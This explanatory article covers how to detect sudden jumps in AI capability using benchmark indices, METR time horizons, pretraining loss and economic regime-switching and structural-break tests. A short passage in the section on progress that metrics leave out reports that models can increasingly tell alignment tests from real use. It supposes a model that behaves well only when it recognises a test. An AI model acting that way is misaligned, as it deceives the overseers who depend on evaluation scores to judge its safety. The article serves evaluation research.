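# Regime-switching models and sudden jumps in AI capability and alignment

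## What is a sudden jump, and how is AI progress measured?

A regime-switching model is a statistical model of data whose underlying rules change from one period to another. Economists, for example, fit such models to economies that move between growth and recession. Each period is called a regime. Within a regime, the data have one average growth rate and one level of noise, and a forecast that extends the past works fairly well until the regime changes.

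AI progress raises the same problem. People who follow the field plot each new model's score against its release date, draw a line through the best scores (the frontier) and extend it. This forecast is sensible only as long as the process behind the scores stays the same. Alignment, meaning how closely a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intended, could also shift abruptly, and there is no equally settled scale for measuring it.

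### Four meanings of "sudden"

An invented index that starts at 100 and rises 15 points a year is growing fast but steadily. Someone who next checks it five years later will find it at 175 and may feel that the change was sudden. But the growth rule never changed, and extending a straight line through the first two years would have given the same result.

A level jump is a one-time step, after which the trend continues at its old rate. In the table below, a release between year 2 and year 3 scores 10 points above the trend, and the index then keeps rising by 15 points a year. In a slope change, the rate changes permanently, here from 15 to 25 points a year from year 2 onward. Both are structural breaks, which are dates at which the parameters of the trend change.

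| Year | Steady growth | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 145 | 155 | 155 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| 5 | 175 | 185 | 205 |

The two series with a break both equal 155 in year 3 and first differ in year 4. A single reading after the break is therefore not enough to tell a level jump from a slope change, even with no noise in the data.

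"Sudden" can also refer to a change in what drives progress, even if the index keeps rising at the same rate. This can happen when developers exhaust one source of improvement and find another that produces equal gains. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is an example of a new driver. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computing power for each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI separately reports an acceleration around that time. A new driver matters to forecasters even when the rate of progress stays the same, because earlier data are little help in predicting how long the new source of gains will last.

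To compare jumps on different scales, one can convert them into time. The size of a discontinuity is the step divided by the earlier yearly rate:

discontinuity in years = points above trend ÷ points gained per year before the step

In the example, this is 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds of a year, so the release delivered 8 months of progress at once. On an index that had been rising 5 points a year, the same 10 points would equal two years of progress. A slope change has no single size because its lead over the old trend keeps growing. In the table, the lead is 8 months at year 3, 16 months at year 4 and two years at year 5. The measure also depends on the estimate of the earlier rate, which is unreliable when the record before the step is short.

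### Why the difference matters for safety

Developers, testers and legislators use forecasts to decide how quickly to prepare for future AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many frontier developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Some safety judgments depend directly on extrapolating a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It based this finding partly on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months. METR added that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

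Suppose a developer needs one safeguard ready when the invented index reaches 160 and a stronger one at 175, and schedules them for years 4 and 5. After the level jump, each deadline arrives 8 months early. After the slope change, the first arrives almost 10 months early and the second more than 14, and the gap keeps growing for later deadlines. A planner who mistakes a slope change for a level jump will catch up once and then fall behind again.

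### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at following instructions. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things.

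A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI made its first reasoning models by training base models on problems that a computer can grade automatically, together with some high-quality data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the "harness", the software that connects the model to tools, lets the model apply it. Progress can come from any of the three, and the measures below differ in how much of that progress they cover.

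### Benchmark accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a model gets right. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that models typically do very poorly on a benchmark at first. Developers then improve the models until scores reach 100%, or a ceiling somewhat below it caused by errors in the questions. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes one to three years.

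Accuracy on a benchmark is informative only in the middle of the benchmark's life. Epoch AI observes that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. On four-option multiple-choice questions, even guessing earns 25% on average. A single benchmark therefore cannot track progress over many years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. Its method resembles item response theory, a family of models from human testing. These models, in the description on Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* page, link a trait that nobody can observe directly to the answers that people give. An examiner who knows which students answered which questions can estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models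 in the place of the students and whole benchmarks in the place of the questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The expected score depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

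On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, the curve implies that a model with capability 130 scores about 12%, one at 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88% and one at 160 scores 98%. Each step is 10 points of capability, but the first two steps each add 38 percentage points of accuracy and the last adds only 10.

A computer searches for the C, D and α values that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark link the two, so the scale can include models that were never tested on the same one. The fit does not use release dates or computing power. This is an advantage for studying jumps because the method does not build a smooth trend into the index.

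The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI sets them by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scores about 126. It solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock competition problems. GPT-5 solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of the much harder FrontierMath set. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

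The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false but defend it as the simplest assumption to try. For example, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks. Because the method fits all results jointly, new results can slightly change the values of older models.

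### Time horizon

METR uses a more concrete unit, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of very slow attempts.

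AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's record:

probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%.

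The logarithms mean that only ratios matter, so a task twice as long as the horizon is as far from it as a task half as long. They also explain why horizons are usually plotted on a log axis. In this study, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. On an ordinary axis one metre tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be a third of a millimetre from the bottom. A log axis gives every doubling the same height, so the natural unit is one doubling, and a straight line means a constant doubling time. Discontinuities can be measured in doublings too. If horizons had been doubling every six months and a new model had a horizon four times the trend, it would be two doublings, or one year, ahead.

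The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model solves every task of that length half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than people who know the code. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

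The bigger difficulty in detecting jumps is imprecise measurement, which could easily hide a small level jump. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, or about two doublings. Only 31 of the tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Models share much of the error because they face the same tasks, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's measured horizon.

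### Pretraining loss

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, without testing it on tasks. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39; at 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as unsure as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens. When the loss falls by 0.1, the probability of the right token has risen by a typical factor of about 1.1.

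In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models on this measure and use it in shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Figures from different companies are hard to compare. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI computes its figures on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it holds out from training. Another company would use different text, and often a different way of splitting text into tokens. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that both differences change the score.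 The safest comparison is between one developer's models on the same text.

Even then, loss covers only pretraining, so it can miss gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

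## Why can a steady-looking metric hide a rapid change?

A metric reduces thousands of successes and failures to one number, which can hide a rapid change. In some cases, AI systems gain an important ability within a year or two even though the process behind the data never changes regime.

### Small errors on long tasks

Many jobs are chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without any error is:

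success = (1 − e)^n

Suppose that the error rate starts at 20% and halves every year.

| Year | Error per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | under 0.01% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.625% | 88% | 53% | 111 steps |

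The agent almost never completes the 100-step task up to year 2, but three years later it succeeds in more than half of its attempts. On a benchmark of single steps, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so each year's gain would be half the previous one and progress would seem to be running out. The agent's 50% horizon in steps, shown in the last column, roughly doubles every year, which gives a straight line on a log axis. The same agent can therefore seem to be slowing down, improving steadily or improving suddenly, depending on which column someone plots.

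There is some evidence that real agents fail in this way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. The same arithmetic is part of the dispute over whether larger models gain abilities suddenly.

The formula is still a simplification, because real agents can notice a mistake and go back. An agent that learned to repair half of its errors would move down one row of the table at once, so a modest new skill could produce a real leap on long tasks. Failure also depends on more than chance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did.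 Success therefore depends heavily on whether a model can handle the particular task at all, and a single missing skill can block a long task until a new model acquires it.

### Averages

Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 benchmarks, and a new model gains 50 percentage points on one of them and nothing on the rest. The average rises by 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 points. If it normally rises 10 points a year, this amounts to six and a half weeks of ordinary progress. A model that gained 1.25 points on every benchmark would raise the average by the same amount.

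Averaging reduces noise. If each benchmark score has an independent random error of about 6 points, the average of 40 has an error of about 1 point. But averaging also shrinks the 50-point leap, which is about eight times the noise on its own benchmark, to 1.25 points, barely more than the noise in the average. The ECI is not a plain average, but it also gives each model a single number, so a leap on only one benchmark will mostly appear as a poor fit between the formula and that benchmark's score.

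An average can hide a jump in a single ability, which is a safety problem if that ability is dangerous. Progress is uneven enough to make this a practical concern. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check an answer, and may not extend to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Averaging coding with this kind of judgment would understate the change in coding and overstate the change in judgment.

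### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark near saturation has little room to show a large gain. On the hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 160 scores 98% and one with capability 180 scores 99.97%. That capability gap is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI, but it adds less than two percentage points of accuracy. Faulty questions make this worse. METR points out that if faulty questions capped scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero, however good the models became.

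A suite with too few long tasks has a similar ceiling. METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, and models outgrew the new suite within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace of slightly less than two doublings a year.

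METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The technology news site The Decoder quotes METR as placing this result "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". A model with a true horizon of 30 hours and one with a horizon of 300 could both solve nearly all the existing tasks, and their scores would hardly differ.

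One remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November 2026. But its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is still becoming more difficult. Longer tasks are also harder to time. Nguyen and Fithian note that even in the earlier suite of 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% and used an expert's estimate instead.

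In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves all models together. An error that grows with task length could make the measured doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

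### Progress that the metric leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 are not the only models that show how much pretraining loss can miss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (the AECI):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
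| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by at most 0.002, while the scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a safety limit defined by loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, with a smaller spread in scores (130, 133 and 140). Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

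Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Someone who followed only loss would have missed the shift to reasoning models. The flat stretch could partly be a measurement error, because OpenAI computed the losses on a small set of data and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, which Mowshowitz doubts. Loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so a metric that covered only the later stages of training would now miss that improvement.

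Developers may also have reasons to keep a metric steady. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports another of Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. A developer could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.

Alignment tests have a similar problem. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looks fake. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could keep the same alignment score for years while its behaviour in real use got worse.

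### Models that are not on the chart

A public chart includes a model only after its developer has revealed it and someone has tested it, and both steps take time. METR warns that its horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it sometimes skips releases. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 but added the result to its chart only on May 8. METR (2026) recorded its observations of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on September 23 and published them on November 9.

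Developers have stronger models than the ones they have released. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points to three such models, dated August, September and November, on charts that Anthropic published in December 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outside experts sometimes get a closer look, but the public may learn little from it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

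A release delay can hide a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer always releases a model six months after finishing it. If its models improve by 15 points a year on an index, its internal models are 7.5 points ahead of its public ones. If the internal rate then doubles to 30 points a year, public scores keep rising at the old rate for the next six months while the internal lead grows to 15 points. During those six months, no statistical analysis of the public scores could detect the change.

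### When the metric creates the jump

The public index can also jump when research has not sped up. If the same developer stopped waiting and released its newest model immediately, the index would rise 7.5 points overnight.

A change in the mix of tests can have a similar effect. Suppose a new model gains 20 points on coding benchmarks and 5 points on all others. An index with two coding benchmarks out of ten rises by 8 points. If its makers had replaced four of the other benchmarks with coding ones, the index would rise by 14. This is a realistic risk because people tend to write new benchmarks for the abilities that are currently improving.

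Uneven spacing on the scale is harder to notice. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly evenly over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

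Suppose, for example, that doubling a task's length normally adds one unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units between 2 and 30 minutes. If successive models gain one unit of ability a year, their horizon normally doubles once a year. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes contains almost four doublings but less than 0.8 units of difficulty, so the models cross it in a little over nine months. Their horizon then goes back to doubling once a year. A chart of the horizon would show a jump even though ability rose at a constant rate.

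Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on tasks held out from the fitting better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. The difference was greatest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But METR's published trend has largely escaped the distortion because its straight-line formula smooths over the flat stretch. After rescaling, the resulting horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of ability, and they suggest that METR may inadvertently have been plotting ability rather than time horizon. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They mainly warn that in the future, difficulty may not keep rising evenly for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

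### Does any scale have the right units?

A more general objection is that there is no single correct scale for AI capability. If one model beats another on nearly every task, we can reasonably call it more capable. But test results alone do not establish how much more capable it is, or whether two gains at different points on the scale are equal.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12. The increase was 7 hours, more than all earlier AI research had achieved, but it was also 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Both calculations are correct. Which one to use depends on whether an extra hour or an extra doubling is the more meaningful unit, and we cannot determine that from the data.

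The ECI has the same problem. Its units depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The index agrees fairly well with the logarithm of the time horizon, but both methods use the same kind of formula to estimate ability from results, so their agreement is weaker support for the scale than it seems.

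The objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of axis. An index that rises 15 points a year plots as a straight line, but if every 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the same progress plotted in hours is a steepening curve.

A sharp break is more robust to the choice of scale. Suppose the index switches from 15 to 25 points a year on a certain date. The horizon then switches from three doublings a year to five on the same date, and the slope on a chart in hours also increases by two thirds at that moment. Any smooth rescaling that keeps the models in order will preserve the date of the break and the ratio of the slopes on either side of it. A jump in level will remain a jump, although its size may change. "Sudden" can therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on finding the one true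 scale, provided the scale has no kink of its own at that point. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this condition can fail.

### Measuring consequences instead

Another option is to measure AI's real-world effects in units people already care about, such as money, working hours, security breaches or scientific discoveries. A doubling of serious security breaches would be important however much the ECI changed that year. One of METR's *Notes*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records to look for an acceleration in discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

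Models often look less capable on tests closer to real work than on benchmarks. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

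In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) reports that the horizons at 80% success inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The exact ratios should be treated cautiously because they compare different kinds of task and depend on converting one scale to another. But they are a good reason not to assume that a jump on a benchmark means an equal jump in useful work.

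Consequences can still jump when capability does not, because they have thresholds. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs a company 30% as much as having an employee do the whole task, and that the employee has to redo every failed attempt. Delegating saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 30% of the time. With the error rates in the first table, the company would start delegating 20-step tasks between years 1 and 2, and 100-step tasks between years 4 and 5. For each kind of task, it would go from delegating none to delegating all within a year, while the error rate kept halving at the same pace.

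Consequences can also arrive long after the ability that makes them possible, since companies need time to adopt a new tool. They therefore give little early warning, though they are a good measure of how much a change matters. If a safeguard took two years to build and had to be ready by the time agents could do most 100-step tasks, work on it would have to start in year 3, when the success rate was still 8%.

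## How do statistical models describe a switch between regimes?

Analysts can't observe a regime directly, so they have to infer from scores whether the process that produced them has changed. Economists have studied this problem for decades because it also arises with recessions and productivity slowdowns. Some of their models allow a regime to end and later return, while others assume that a change is permanent. Anyone predicting the next change in AI progress has to choose between these assumptions, often with little evidence for either.

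Both approaches are easiest to follow with gains instead of levels. If someone measures an index of AI capability every month, the gain is how much it has risen since the month before. Under steady growth, the gains scatter around a constant average. A level jump appears as one very large gain, and a slope change appears as a lasting shift in the average.

### A model in which regimes come and go

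Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated the shifts themselves as random events. He was studying the growth of US output, and the simplest version of his Markov-switching model is:

y_t = m(s_t) + ε_t

Here y_t is the gain in period t, s_t is the regime in that period, m(s_t) is the average gain in that regime, and ε_t is random noise with standard deviation σ. The analyst sees y_t but not s_t. Hamilton's original version also let each quarter's growth depend on how much growth in each of the previous four quarters differed from the average for its regime.

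The model also needs a rule for how regimes follow one another. Hamilton assumed that the probability of next period's regime depends only on the current regime, which is what "Markov" means. For the invented index, let the average gain be 0.7 points a month in a slow regime and 1.3 in a fast one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The transition matrix lists the probabilities of staying and switching:

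| Regime this month | Slow next month | Fast next month |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If p is the probability of staying, a regime lasts exactly k months with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), and the average of this distribution is:

expected duration = 1/(1 − p)

The slow regime therefore lasts 50 months on average and the fast one 100. In the long run the index spends 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.01), or two thirds, of its time in the fast regime.

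A constant p implies that a regime's chance of ending doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. This may be wrong even for recessions. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997) drops the assumption and finds that US contractions became more likely to end as they went on, while expansions became less likely to end.

### From gains to probabilities

Hamilton's filter uses each new gain to update the probability of each regime. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) describes the three-step calculation.

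The analyst first predicts this month's regime from last month's probabilities, before looking at the new gain:

predicted P(fast) = 0.99 × P(fast last month) + 0.02 × P(slow last month)

The analyst then calculates how likely the new gain would be in each regime. A gain of 1.5 is 0.2 points from the fast average and 0.8 points from the slow one. If the noise is normally distributed, that gain is 3.3 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. A gain of 1.0 would be equally likely in both, so it would not be evidence for either.

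Finally, Bayes's rule combines the prediction with these likelihoods, written L:

updated P(fast) = predicted P(fast) × L(fast) ÷ [predicted P(fast) × L(fast) + predicted P(slow) × L(slow)]

Suppose the analyst starts out 95% sure that the index is in the slow regime, and then sees three gains of 1.5 in a row:

| Month | Gain | P(fast) before the gain | P(fast) after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 20% |
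| 2 | 1.5 | 21% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% | 75% |

The first high gain is probably noise, since the fast regime was unlikely beforehand. The third is the same size but leaves the analyst fairly confident that the fast regime is in effect, because the evidence has accumulated. A fourth gain of 1.5 would raise the probability of the fast regime to 91%, while a gain of 0.7 would lower it to 59%.

These results depend heavily on the analyst's assumed switching probability. If the analyst had been certain at the start that the regime was slow, the same three gains would have raised the probability of "fast" to 51% with a 2% monthly chance of leaving the slow regime, but to only 9% with a 0.2% chance.

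The two-regime version also can't represent a one-time jump in level. Suppose a single release lifts the index by 5 points, after which gains of 0.7 a month resume. The probability of the "fast" regime rises to 99.9% and stays above 50% for the next five months, although the rate of progress never changed. The analyst could add a short-lived third regime for such jumps, or use a noise distribution in which extreme values are more likely. Hamilton (2016) notes in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* that the noise doesn't have to follow a normal distribution.

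In practice the analyst doesn't know the averages, the noise or the transition matrix either. The denominator of the update formula is the model's predicted probability density for the new gain. Multiplying these densities over the whole series gives the likelihood of the data, and a computer searches for the parameter values that maximize it. Engineers used the same structure, called a hidden Markov model, for speech recognition, and AI researchers have since applied it to training runs.

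### What the model found about recessions

In US data for 1952–1984, Hamilton found one regime in which output grew by about 1.2% a quarter and another in which it shrank by about 0.4%. The probability of staying in the same regime the next quarter was 0.905 for growth and 0.755 for decline, which implies average lengths of about ten and a half quarters and four quarters. Hamilton calculated that a typical recession permanently lowered the level of output by 3%.

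The regimes closely resembled what economists already called expansions and recessions. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides the official dates of US recessions. Hamilton's 2016 survey compares the values implied by those dates with the values that the model estimates from output alone, for 1947–2004:

| Quantity | From the official dates | From output alone |
|---|---|---|
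| Average growth in expansion, annual rate | 4.5% | 4.62% |
| Average growth in recession, annual rate | −1.2% | −0.48% |
| Probability that an expansion continues another quarter | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Probability that a recession continues another quarter | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The estimates in the right-hand column were made without the committee's dates, so their agreement with those dates is good evidence that they reflect something real. The fitting procedure will divide any noisy series into better and worse periods, so two-regime estimates alone would not rule out the view that a recession is only a run of bad luck in an economy whose rules never change. Hamilton discusses this view and rejects it.

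The estimates are also more fragile than they appear in the table. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the 1989 model to revised data and got similar estimates only when he used the same years and particular starting values for the computer search. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and in both the "recession" regime was a sharp drop that usually lasted a single quarter. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, Hamilton's solution disappeared. A version with three regimes (recession, normal growth and rapid growth) was more robust. The documentation of the statistics software Estima reports a similar difficulty with data up to 2000, and notes that there was only one rather modest recession after 1982.

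Boldin describes another problem that matters for short series. If each regime can have its own noise level, the fitting procedure can increase the likelihood without limit by assigning one data point its own regime and shrinking that regime's noise toward zero. On an AI chart, one exceptional model could become a regime in this way. Hamilton had 131 quarters of data and seven recessions, and the result still depended on the choice of years.

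### Testing for a break that lasts

Some changes never reverse, or at least have not reversed so far. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, identifies a single break in US productivity growth, most likely in the early 1970s. The break roughly halved steady growth, from 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. This difference is small compared with ordinary quarterly fluctuations, but over 20 years it adds up to more than 25% of output.

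If the analyst knows the date of a possible break, the classic tool is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits the data once with the same parameters throughout and once with separate parameters before and after the date. Separate parameters always fit at least as well, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. In the notation of Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, slightly simplified, the test statistic is:

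F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) ÷ k] ÷ [SSE₂ ÷ (n − m)]

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors for the model without a break, and SSE₂ is the sum for the model with one. There are n data points, k parameters that may change at the break, and m parameters in total in the model with a break.

In 40 months of the invented index, gains average 0.7 in the first 20 months and 1.1 in the last 20, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. The squared errors total 11.1 with one average for all 40 months and 9.5 with a separate average for each half. F is therefore 1.6 ÷ (9.5 ÷ 38), or 6.4. Without a break, F would exceed about 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the change is significant by the usual standard.

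Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result may reflect a change at some time other than the date tested. For example, an analyst who tested for a break in the month the first reasoning model came out could get a significant result from a speed-up that began half a year earlier for a different reason.

### The price of searching for the date

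Usually the analyst doesn't know the date of the break. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed running the Chow test at every possible date and keeping the largest F. This maximum is called the sup-F statistic ("sup" is short for supremum). The date with the largest F also gives the smallest sum of squared errors, so it serves as an estimate of when the break happened.

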